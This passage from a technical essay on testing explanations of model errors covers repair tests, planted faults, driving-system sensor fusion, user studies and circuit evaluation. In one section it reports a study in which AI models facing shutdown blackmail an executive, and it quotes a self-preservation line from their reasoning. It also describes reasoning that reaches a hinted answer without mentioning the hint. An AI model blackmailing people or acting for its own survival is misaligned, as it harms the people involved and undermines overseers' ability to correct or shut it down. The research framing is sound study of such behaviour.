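Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. A new fact may break a chain of claims that the old one had supported, or the model may invent the later claims independently and happen to do so less often after a new beginning. The selection of answers favours the second explanation. The study included only answers that contained a wrong fact with further claims built on it, so a fresh continuation would tend to look better whatever the new fact was. Li and Harrison's low-scoring captions have the same bias.

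The results may differ for facts that a model has learned. Sadi and colleagues chose questions that the models could almost never answer, so there was hardly any knowledge for an early mistake to suppress.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026) studies how small models repair their own code, using similar controls that it calls placebos. These placebos have the same form as the real help but lack its useful content. Among the versions that changed the models' weights, the one trained on deliberately mismatched error information scored highest.

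### Failures that a second attempt would have fixed

When a system samples its outputs, an error may disappear simply because the system tries again. This matters especially for *agents*, language models that carry out a task in many steps. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore credit a repair only with the success it adds:

R = p(h, a′) − p(h, a)

Here h is everything that happened before the suspected step, a is the original action and a′ is its replacement. Each p is the probability that the agent completes the task if it continues from h and the given action. If 50% of runs succeed after the repair but 40% succeed with the original action, the repair adds only 10 percentage points, and most of the runs it appears to rescue would have succeeded anyway.

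A large share of failed runs can succeed when replayed unchanged. *MASIF* (2026) replayed failed runs of multi-agent systems from a suspicious step, once with a correction and once without. In a system that solves mathematics problems from the GSMPlus collection, replaying without any change rescued 42.1% of the failed runs, and correcting the step brought no clear additional benefit. *DoVer* (2025) reports that targeted repairs recovered 49% of failures on GSMPlus. The experiments differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the effect of the repairs, but it is hard to judge the repairs from the 49% without knowing how often an unchanged rerun would have succeeded.

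Liao and Liang also avoid simply keeping the best of several attempts. They use one set of runs to choose a repair and another to measure its effect, so a repair that looked good by luck loses its advantage in the second set. For a deterministic captioner such as 3M, the equivalent would be to use other pictures to choose one replacement style in advance.

Their main finding is that the best repair depends on which model continues the task. In one household task, the best repair for a model with 7 billion parameters was to send the agent to the fridge at the start. For a model with 14 billion, the same action was the best repair at step 20, because the larger model could already succeed from the start without help. The smaller model's success rate was 25 points lower when the researchers chose its repairs using the larger model instead of the smaller model's own runs. A repair test should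 therefore use the model that made the error, even if a stronger model is more reliable.

Another useful control is to repair a step that nobody suspects. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compares repairing the suspected step with repairing a random step or the last step. But for the suspected step, the model receives a list of symptoms and evidence from the failed run, while for the other steps it receives only a general request to check its work. If repairing the suspected step works better, the reason may be the extra information rather than the choice of step. Giving the model the same information in all three cases would separate these two effects.

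### When one sensor was right and the system still failed

The error may also come from how a system combines its inputs. Driving systems offer clear examples, because one can compare each sensor's reading and the combined result with another vehicle's true position.

*Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that uses a camera and radar. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar put the cyclist at 3.9 metres, while the camera put the cyclist at 11.8 metres with very low confidence. Openpilot's rule for combining the two estimates ignores all vehicles ahead if the camera's confidence is 50% or less, so the car hit the cyclist without slowing down.

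The researchers speak of a *fusion fault* when at least one sensor is clearly closer to the truth than the combined result:

min d(Sⱼ, G) + ε < d(F, G)

Sⱼ is the reading of sensor j, G is the true value, F is the combined result, d is the distance between two values, and ε is a tolerance for small errors. The minimum is over all sensors.

A fusion fault does not necessarily cause a crash, so Zhong and colleagues added a repair test. They reran the simulation and, starting 2.5 seconds before the crash, replaced the combining rule with one that always passes on the most accurate sensor reading. If the car no longer crashed, they blamed the original rule. They found more than 150 such errors.

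They also checked whether chance could explain the results. Delays in communication between the simulator and Openpilot can change the outcome of a run, so they made the communication synchronous. They then repeated 100 runs with a crash and 100 without one, changing nothing. All 200 ended as before, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. The agent experiments need this same control.

The diagnosis still depends on when the repair begins. The method found an average of 48.6 distinct fusion errors when the repair began 1.5 seconds before the crash, and 58.3 when it began 3.5 seconds before. An earlier repair gives the car more time to brake, so some of the additional crashes may also have involved slow braking or poor planning that the better information compensated for.

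Zhong and colleagues recognise that some changes would prevent crashes for the wrong reason. If the combining rule's output always included a stationary vehicle ahead, the car would never move. They therefore require a replacement that still lets the car complete its journey.

The replacement in the researchers' test requires ground truth, which is not available in a real car. They also built a practical rule that gives radar more influence and tracks vehicles that are about to cut in. It prevented 137 of 182 distinct crashes without any change to the sensors, which is good evidence that the original combining rules made poor use of the available information. But the researchers designed the new rule after studying these crashes, and they did not report whether it causes new ones on previously safe drives.

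### Finding several faults in one driving system

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, extended repair tests to all the modules that detect, combine and track objects. They replace a suspected module's output with the correct output, run the system again and check whether the failure disappears. To save time, they repair half of a chain of modules at once. If the failure remains, the other half must contain a fault.

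In one test, the driving system Apollo failed to report two pedestrians who were visible in the camera image. Correcting the camera detector alone did not help, because the module that combines the sensors discarded the correct detections. Apollo reported the pedestrians only when the researchers corrected both modules. Someone who had tested only the detector would have wrongly concluded that it was not at fault.

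In simulations with two planted faults, the new method found 90% of the faults. Two older methods found 43% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from finding one fault in each pair. One stops searching once it finds a cause, and the other discards too many suspects when a failure has several causes.

Wang and colleagues define a cause as a fault that can produce the failure by itself. They leave out failures that need several faults together and write that they have not found any. Yet some of their cases seem to need more than one fault. In one, a neural network missed a cyclist next to a car, and a separate method that groups laser measurements merged the cyclist with the car. If either had worked, the system could have reported the cyclist. When a similar failure occurred with a pedestrian on a real road, correcting the grouping method alone was enough to fix it.

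One can also study combination faults by keeping a bad input and changing the model. In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues gave language models texts with planted false statements, such as one that named Sydney as the capital of Australia. They compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which combine information differently but learned from the same data. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the way a model combines information affects whether a bad input becomes an error. But the prompt asked what the capital was according to the text and told the models to answer only from it. "Sydney" was therefore the right answer, and Mamba's lower figure may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions.

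A direct repair of this kind would be difficult for 3M. A driving system's combined result is a distance or a speed, and the simulator provides the true value. 3M combines its encoding and descriptions into internal numbers whose correct values nobody knows. One can only correct the inputs and see whether the error remains. If it does, the combination may be the cause, but so may training, decoding or the references.

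## Measuring how often the diagnoses are right and whether they help people

Li and Harrison report that their decision tree was 64.25% accurate on 3M and 84.26% accurate on 2MT. Randomly guessing among the three inputs would be right a third of the time, so both figures look good.

But Li and Harrison's 64% is the rate at which two of their methods agree, not how often the tree is right. They took the "right" answers from their removal procedure, which can itself attribute an error to a harmless input. Some of the agreement may come from shared weaknesses, since both methods rely on the same references and tend to attribute errors to the style.

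### Simple rules that score about as well

A rule that ignores the caption can match nearly as many labels as the tree does. When Li and Harrison applied the removal procedure to 3M, they blamed the style 1,041 times, the descriptions 378 times and the encoding 300 times. Always answering "style" would match 61% of these 1,719 labels.

The tree may also get two guesses, because it names a main suspect and a second one. Li and Harrison do not state whether a diagnosis counts as correct only if the main suspect matches the label, or also if the second one does. If either counts, the tree has stronger competition:

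| Rule | Labels matched (of 1,719) |
|---|---|
| One input at random | 33% |
| Always "style" | 61% |
| Two inputs at random | 67% |
| Always "style" and "descriptions" | 83% |

Two random inputs are a slightly too strong baseline for the tree, because in 19 of its 36 cells the tree lists only one input, with "other" as the second suspect. If the captions were spread evenly over the cells, randomly guessing as many inputs as the tree lists in each cell would be right 49% of the time.

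The total of 1,719 is uncertain. In the paper on the tree, Li and Harrison report 1,989 single-input errors for the same number of low-scoring captions. They do not explain the 270 additional errors or break the total down by input. If the earlier counts still hold, always answering "style" would score between 52%, if none of the additional errors are style errors, and 66%, if all of them are.

The paper also doesn't state whether the accuracy covers only the 1,989 single-input errors or all 4,982 low-scoring captions. If it covers all of them, 2,993 captions have no single faulty input, and the tree could be right about these only by answering "other". Always answering "other" would then score 60%, again close to the tree's result.

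The 84% for 2MT is even harder to judge, because there is no breakdown of its 4,164 single-input errors. If 80% of them were style errors, always answering "style" would score 80%. Li and Harrison suggest that the tree did better on 2MT because more of that model's errors come from a single input. That would directly explain the result if the accuracy covers all low-scoring captions, but if it covers only single-input errors, their share of the total should not matter by itself.

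The paper also describes the results as the chance that a human could find the main source of an error. But the evaluation had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people would reach the same answers as the tree.

### Planting a known fault

A better test is to create a fault on purpose, so the researchers know the cause, and then see whether a method finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, but put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest.

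Before testing any explanations, the researchers checked that the network had learned the intended fault, which was to classify images by their background. They gave it pictures of skies and bamboo forests without any animals, and it sorted 97% of them by background. A good explanation of its predictions should therefore point to the background.

They then applied 15 methods that mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a prediction. Most of the resulting heat maps did emphasise the background. The methods did less well with other planted faults:

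- **Wrong training labels.** The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. A picture's heat map looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.
- **Lost weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the top. Several methods produced nearly the same heat map as before, so their maps do not depend on what the upper layers have learned.
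- **Unfamiliar pictures.** They gave networks pictures of a kind that did not occur in their training data. Some of the maps looked like those from a network trained on such pictures, although the two ranked the individual pixels very differently.

A method can therefore find one kind of fault and miss another, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

The same approach would work for 3M. One could replace a description or an encoding with one from another photograph, or request a sweet caption for a picture whose reference captions are anxious. A case should count as an error with a known cause only if the original caption was good and the new one is bad. The test should also include cases with sound inputs, to see whether the method wrongly identifies one of them as faulty.

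### Planted faults in systems that search documents

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, built a test of this kind for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The stages of such a system typically rewrite the question, convert it into numbers, retrieve passages, rank them and write an answer. Their program changes the input or output of one stage while the system is running, so the later stages react to the fault as they would to a real one.

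They used these faults to test RAGLog, their own diagnostic tool, which reads a system's logs and judges each stage without a reference answer. For comparison, they gave the same logs to two general-purpose coding agents. They also tested all three on faults that had occurred naturally. The table shows F1, a score that is 1 if a method finds every fault and never blames a sound stage:

| Method | Planted faults | Natural faults |
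|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Codex | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The three methods performed almost equally on planted faults, but the agents missed more than half of the faulty stages on natural faults. Planted faults are probably easier to notice, so a test that used only them would have made the agents look nearly as good as the specialised tool. RAGLog also had an advantage because it had learned from labelled runs how to weigh its evidence. The labels for natural faults are also less certain, because they depend on judgments about each stage rather than on a known change.

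A faulty stage does not always produce a wrong answer. Among 1,500 natural runs, 37% had at least one faulty stage, and more than a third of those still ended in a correct answer. In one of the paper's illustrations, an employee asks what GDPR stands for. The search misses the section that defines the term, but the language model answers correctly from its training, so there is no error to explain.

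A planted fault can likewise have no effect if later stages compensate for it. In runs where the fault did take effect, RAGLog flagged the right stage 90% of the time, and the two agents did so 80% and 87% of the time.

This makes it important to state which runs a figure covers. *SSCBench* (2026), a test for agents that use tools, plants a fault in a task only if the agent has already solved that task without it, because otherwise the agent might have failed anyway. It also gives separate results for runs in which the agent never used the planted false information. Pothuru and colleagues likewise start from questions that the system answered correctly, and they measure a diagnosis only if the final answer is wrong.

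Pothuru and colleagues also report accuracy separately for each search position, which shows that one method succeeds only because it nearly always gives the same answer. The method selects the first search whose passages contain too few words of the correct final answer. It was right 91% of the time when the fault was planted in the first of three searches, but never when it was planted in the second or third. It named the first search in 96 of the 100 failures. Overall it was right in 39 of them, while always naming the first search would have been right in 43.

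They also checked whether a language model acting as judge had a similar tendency to favour the middle search. In a second set of tests, they changed a single fact in otherwise relevant passages. The judge named the second search 49% of the time when the fault was there, 20% when it was in the first search, and 3% when it was in the third. The judge was therefore responding to the fault and not just favouring the middle position.

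Both of these methods received the correct answer to the question, so they share the tree's limitation to test sets.

### What to report

Suppose that researchers test a diagnostic method on 200 captions. They plant a fault in one of the three inputs for 150 of them and leave the inputs of the other 50 alone. These are invented results:

| Planted fault | Method answers "style" | "Descriptions" | "Encoding" | "No faulty input" | Total |
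|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 45 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Descriptions | 15 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| Encoding | 25 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 50 |
| None | 20 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 105 | 46 | 19 | 30 | 200 |

*Recall* is the share of faults of one kind that the method finds. For the style it is 45 out of 50. *Precision* is the share of the method's accusations that are right, which for the style is 45 out of 105. F1 combines the two:

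F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Input | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90% | 43% | 0.58 |
| Descriptions | 60% | 65% | 0.63 |
| Encoding | 24% | 63% | 0.35 |

The method's apparent success at finding style faults is misleading, because it answers "style" for more than half of all captions and most of those answers are wrong. It rarely diagnoses an encoding fault, but 63% of those diagnoses are right, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to replace an encoding. Someone who wants to find every bad encoding would care more that the method finds only 24% of them.

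The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without a faulty input in which the method still identifies one as faulty. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Li and Harrison's tree always selects one of the three inputs as the most likely cause, so its false-alarm rate would be 100%. Some of the cases without a faulty input should have bad captions, which one could produce by, for example, lowering the maximum caption length so that the program cuts off sentences.

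Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of faults. For the 150 captions with a planted fault, the method is right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for always answering "style". If the faults had the same proportions as Li and Harrison's 1,719 labels, it would be right 72% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "style". Its accuracy would rise by 14 points, but its advantage would shrink from 25 points to 11. We can therefore learn little from comparing the tree's accuracy on 3M and 2MT unless we know the mix of errors in each.

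The method found 12 of 50 encoding faults, and with so small a sample, the 95% interval for its recall is wide, about 14% to 37%. The interval should be wider still if several of the faults come from the same picture, because those faults are not independent. Pothuru and colleagues plant several faults per question, so they calculate their intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single failures.

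### Guessing what a model got wrong

Even a correct diagnosis may not help anyone understand an error, and only a study with people can show whether it does. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier's mistakes. They showed crowdworkers a picture that the classifier had mislabeled, along with the correct label, and asked them to guess from five options which wrong label the classifier had chosen. In one condition, the workers also saw five heat maps of the picture.

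| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 200, half in each condition | 200, all in both conditions |
| Workers | 45, most of them in both conditions | 105, each in one condition |
| Guesses | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Correct without heat maps | 81% | 73% |
| Correct with heat maps | 73% | 63% |

The maps made people worse at the task in both experiments, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The second experiment is more convincing because both groups saw the same pictures.

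The effect of the maps depended on the type of mistake. In the second experiment, they lowered accuracy from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused two things that look alike, and from 59% to 41% when it had inferred an object from its surroundings, such as a shower curtain from a bathroom. The maps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had looked at only part of an object or had chosen the wrong object from several, but those differences could be due to chance.

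The task's design may explain some of this. Shen and Huang drew the four other options at random from the classifier's 1,000 labels, so a worker could often succeed by choosing the option that looked most like the picture. Maps that hide much of the picture could make this harder. Workers can also do this without understanding why the classifier failed, so the task measures whether people can predict a mistake, not whether they can identify its cause.

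Yin and Neubig ran a similar test of their contrastive explanations, which show why a language model preferred one word to another. Ten graduate students in machine learning each read 400 sentence beginnings and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The model was wrong in half the cases. Besides the gradient scores, Yin and Neubig tested *erasure*, which scores each input word by how much the prediction changes without it.

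| Explanation | Correct guesses overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Overall, contrastive explanations helped a little, and Yin and Neubig found a statistically significant advantage over ordinary explanations. But the cases that matter most for explaining errors are those in which the model was wrong, and the best accuracy there was 52.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. That figure comes from about 400 guesses, so it is compatible with participants having no ability to predict the model's mistakes. The participants also knew far more about language models than the users Li and Harrison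 had in mind.

Participants rated contrastive erasure useful 18 percentage points more often than ordinary erasure, but the accuracy of their guesses improved by only 1.5 points. Still, with contrastive erasure, they guessed correctly 70.5% of the time when they found the explanation useful and 53.7% when they didn't, though they may have given higher ratings on easier sentences.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested their planted faults on people. In their study, 54 participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps of one of three types, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings for three of the classifiers were:

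| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier with the wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predicted breeds were wrong. The heat maps mattered more for the classifier that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Although the maps had passed the technical test for this fault, participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps gave this classifier the same median rating as the one without a fault.

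### Trusting an answer less and judging it better

Conflicting outputs may make people more cautious without helping them understand anything. To tell caution from understanding, a study has to include correct outputs, because someone who merely trusts a system less will reject more of its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, included both. They had 308 people each answer eight difficult questions with two possible answers, after reading a response from an invented language model called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Some responses also contained an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

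| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The difference is negative at the top because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources improved people's judgment, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

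By chance, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The rest of the time, they answered correctly.

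Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was automatically right. The 14-point rise in accuracy is therefore the same result as the 14-point fall in agreement, and isn't separate evidence that people understood the mistake. None of the explanations for right answers contained contradictions, so we cannot tell whether contradictions would have led people to reject right answers too. The three questions may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the contradictions.

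Some participants understood what was wrong. One worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50% than to 66%. The explanation in this case contained the facts needed to correct the answer, but a system's alternative outputs may not. Even when shown a contradiction, people still accepted the wrong answer more than two thirds of the time.

These contradictions were all within a single response. Kim and colleagues point to earlier findings that contradictions *between* responses can also reduce reliance on wrong answers. Two conflicting answers may make people read more carefully and think less of the system, but a third answer does not necessarily help further. People can react this way without knowing why the answers conflict. For example, someone who reads that the Canadian prime minister in 1920 was Borden, and then that it was Meighen, may stop trusting the model without noticing that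 the question is ambiguous.

A test of Li and Harrison's idea would have to ask people what caused an error. One could plant faults in 3M's inputs, show people the resulting captions, and ask them to name the faulty input or say that there is none. Half of them would also see captions of the same picture in other styles. If those captions help people understand errors, that group should name the right input more often, without blaming sound inputs more often. Both groups would need to see the five descriptions, so that any improvement can be attributed to the extra captions rather than the descriptions.

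## Criteria that separate a real explanation from a plausible one

An explanation of a model's output is *faithful* if it states what produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either property without the other. A program trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing ensures that they are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that the model never used.

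An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Suppose a program highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, even though those words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Studies of how well people judge answers therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

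Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against testing faithfulness with human-written correct answers, because these reflect what a model should have done. A reference is needed to show that a caption is wrong, but Li and Harrison's decision tree also uses the references to determine which input caused the error. It therefore tends to attribute errors to inputs that differ from what a person would write, whether or not the captioner used them.

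### Why a few outputs fit many stories

Readers can easily find a plausible explanation for alternative outputs because they usually see only a few outputs and can think of many causes. Suppose a reader considers six causes, each with an independent 50% chance of fitting the outputs they see. The probability that at least one cause fits is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%.

Something like this happened with the bicycle caption. If the romantic caption had repeated "a bike on a bike", that would have supported Li and Harrison's suspicion of the description. But they also took the phrase's disappearance as confirmation. An observation supports a diagnosis only if a different observation would have counted against it.

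### Seven criteria

One protection is to decide in advance what would count against a diagnosis:

| Criterion | Observation that would fail it |
|---|---|
| The account explains why the wrong output occurred and not the right one | The named cause favours the right output just as much |
| Changing the named input changes the error more than a control change does | A harmless rewording removes the error just as often |
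| Changing other inputs does not change the error | The error also disappears when a different input changes |
| The account predicts the particular wrong output | It leads to the right output or to a different wrong one |
| The account holds when one samples the outputs again | The effect appears in one sample but not across many |
| No rival cause fits equally well | Another cause would have produced the same observations |
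| The account predicts new cases | The same fault elsewhere does not produce the same kind of error |

The most important criterion comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and Miller (2018) adopts it in *Contrastive Explanation*. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Yin and Neubig apply the same idea to single words with their contrastive scores.

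Miller also separates two questions that are easy to confuse: why a system gave one output rather than another in the same case, and why it gave different outputs in two cases. Comparing captions in two styles answers the second question. The humorous caption contains "a bike on a bike", the romantic one does not, and only the style differs, so the style explains the difference. Explaining the error means answering the first question, why the humorous caption says "a bike on a bike" rather than just "a bike", and the reason may be the description.

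A diagnosis with several steps also needs an end-to-end test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a description may change a captioner's internal state, and that state may determine the caption, yet correcting the description may not change the caption.

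Few accounts will meet every criterion perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation of a complex model to be an approximation and recommend measuring how faithful it is for particular tasks and inputs. Most of the criteria allow this kind of measurement. For instance, a repair might remove an error in 60% of samples, while a control change removes it in 20%.

### Reproducing the particular mistake

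In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of how a model works reproduce the model's mistakes. The explanations were *circuits*, small parts of a model that supposedly perform a task. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model, for example by replacing its internal values with averages, and compare the circuit's answers with the full model's.

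In the main task, GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "Sara and Courtney went to the park, and Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. The researchers tested one circuit that people had worked out by hand and three that automated methods had found:

| Circuit | Right choices reproduced | Errors reproduced |
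|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There were only two possible names, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the right answer. A circuit's high agreement with GPT-2 on right answers is weak evidence that it explains GPT-2. A rule that always picks the right name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of all the sentences, slightly more often than the manual circuit, which agrees on about 98.8%. We can tell whether a circuit explains GPT-2 or merely performs the task only by checking it against GPT-2's errors.

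Errors are often close calls that a small disturbance can reverse, which could explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right choices that were about equally close. On a set of science questions, one circuit from Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all right choices, 54.9% of errors, and only 46.7% of the equally close right choices. But on the task with names, a gap remained for every circuit. The gap doesn't appear in every task, since one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right choices in a task about documenting Python functions.

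The researchers then searched for what the manual circuit lacked. They added 63 components, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 had got wrong:

| Circuit | Right choices reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| Manual with the 63 additions | 98.9% | 75.1% |
| Manual with comparable random additions | not reported here | 17.3–41.3% |
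| Manual with a bias towards the wrong name | 98.9% | 20.4% |

The last row is an important control because any circuit that gives more wrong answers will reproduce more errors by chance. In another of their experiments, changing how they disabled the rest of the model reproduced more errors, but a simple bias did at least as well.

Adding heads to the circuit also revealed that the object word, such as "bone", contributed to some errors. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads had drawn from this word with information from the word "snack", it restored the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The object has no bearing on who receives it, so a plausible explanation would probably have left it out.

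Matching the model's exact mistake is stronger evidence for an explanation when the output is a caption than when it is a choice between two names. The diagnosis "humorous style" predicts only that the caption will be bad in some way, whereas "copied from the description" predicts five particular words in a particular order. Zhang and colleagues still treat exact reproduction as necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can predict the right mistake while being wrong about how the model made it.

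### Testing a stated reason by sampling again

A language model's stated reason for its behavior is easy to mistake for the cause. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that it will be shut down that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail, and their written reasoning can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader of one such text will probably conclude that the model acted to preserve itself.

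The test had four steps:

1. For each of four models, collect 20 pieces of reasoning that end in blackmail.
2. Go back to the point just before a given sentence and have the model continue from there, 100 times per sentence.
3. If the content of the sentence comes back later in a continuation, sample again from that point until it stays away.
4. Compare the outcomes with and without the content. There were six kinds of outcome, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

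The third step matters because a model may rewrite a removed sentence later in its output. Self-preservation sentences stopped reappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them, fewer than any other kind of sentence.

The researchers measured the change in outcomes as

D = Σ p′ log(p′ / p)

where p is the probability of an outcome with the sentence, p′ is its probability when the content is absent, and the sum runs over the outcomes. D is 0 if nothing changes. For self-preservation sentences it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, each with a probability of 50%, a value of 0.003 would mean a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more influence.

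The stated reason therefore had little effect on what followed. The threat of a shutdown may still have had a larger effect, because the emails announcing it remained in the prompt throughout. Testing the threat itself would require changing those emails. Macar and colleagues also caution that a motive could exist inside a model without appearing in its text.

The researchers' other experiments show that a test can miss a real cause if it makes an unnatural change. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other texts had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely.

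A repair test can also fail by removing a cause too late. In one experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first part of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the reasoning it received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The hint had already influenced the reasoning, so deleting it from the question no longer removed its effect. A repair test should therefore correct the input before the model starts writing.

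### The bicycle caption under each criterion

Li and Harrison's diagnosis is that the description "a bike on a bike" caused the same words in the humorous caption. It does not do well overall:

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the wrong output and not the right one | Partly met | The description contains the mistake, but "a man riding a bicycle" was also available |
| Named input matters more than a control | Untested | Li and Harrison report no caption with this description changed |
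| Other inputs do not matter | Failed for the style, untested for the encoding | The phrase disappeared in the romantic style |
| Predicts the particular output | Met | All five words match, in the same order |
| Holds when one samples again | Untested | Beam search gives only one caption |
| No rival fits equally well | Not met | The captioner may have repeated itself |
| Predicts new cases | Failed once, otherwise untested | The romantic caption had the same description but not the phrase |

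Li and Harrison removed and replaced inputs only for captions in the 215 personality styles, not for this one.

The style is the only input that anyone has shown to affect the phrase. 3M's search is deterministic and only the style changed, so the captioner would not have written "a bike on a bike" without the humorous style. But an input can cause an error without being wrong itself. The label "humorous" was correct, and the error may have required both a bad description and a style that led the captioner to use that description.

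The result also depends on what counts as the error. If the error is the exact phrase, the change of style removed it, but if the error is giving one man two vehicles, it remained, because the romantic caption has a motorcycle and a bike. Someone who chooses between these definitions after seeing both captions can decide whether the diagnosis passes.

The most serious competing explanation is that 3M repeated itself. 3M has a penalty for repeated words, presumably because captioners like it tend to repeat them. It might have written "a bike on a" without using the description and then repeated "bike". The match with the description makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

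An experiment on new photographs of dogs could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could replace one description of each photograph with "a dog on a dog" and count how often the phrase appears in the captions with and without the change. The phrase should become much more common if the captioner copies bad descriptions, but the change should make little difference if the captioner merely repeats itself. For the bicycle photograph, they could replace beam search with random sampling and compare 100 captions generated with the original description to 100 generated with a corrected one.

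### When either of two faults would be enough

The criteria have a weakness when two inputs are faulty and each would cause the error by itself. Suppose that a description of a cyclist reads "a man on a motorcycle" and that the encoding also wrongly indicates a motorcycle. Let D and E be 1 if the description and the encoding are faulty and 0 if they are correct, and let M be 1 if the caption mentions a motorcycle. If either fault is enough, then

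M = max(D, E)

| Repaired input | D | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Description | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Encoding | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repairing either input alone has no more effect than a control change, so the criteria seem to rule out both faults as causes. Yet these two faults are the only causes of the motorcycle error. Mueller argues that tests on the internal parts of neural networks systematically miss causes of this kind.

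Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would burn it down. In simplified form, their definition makes a fact a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

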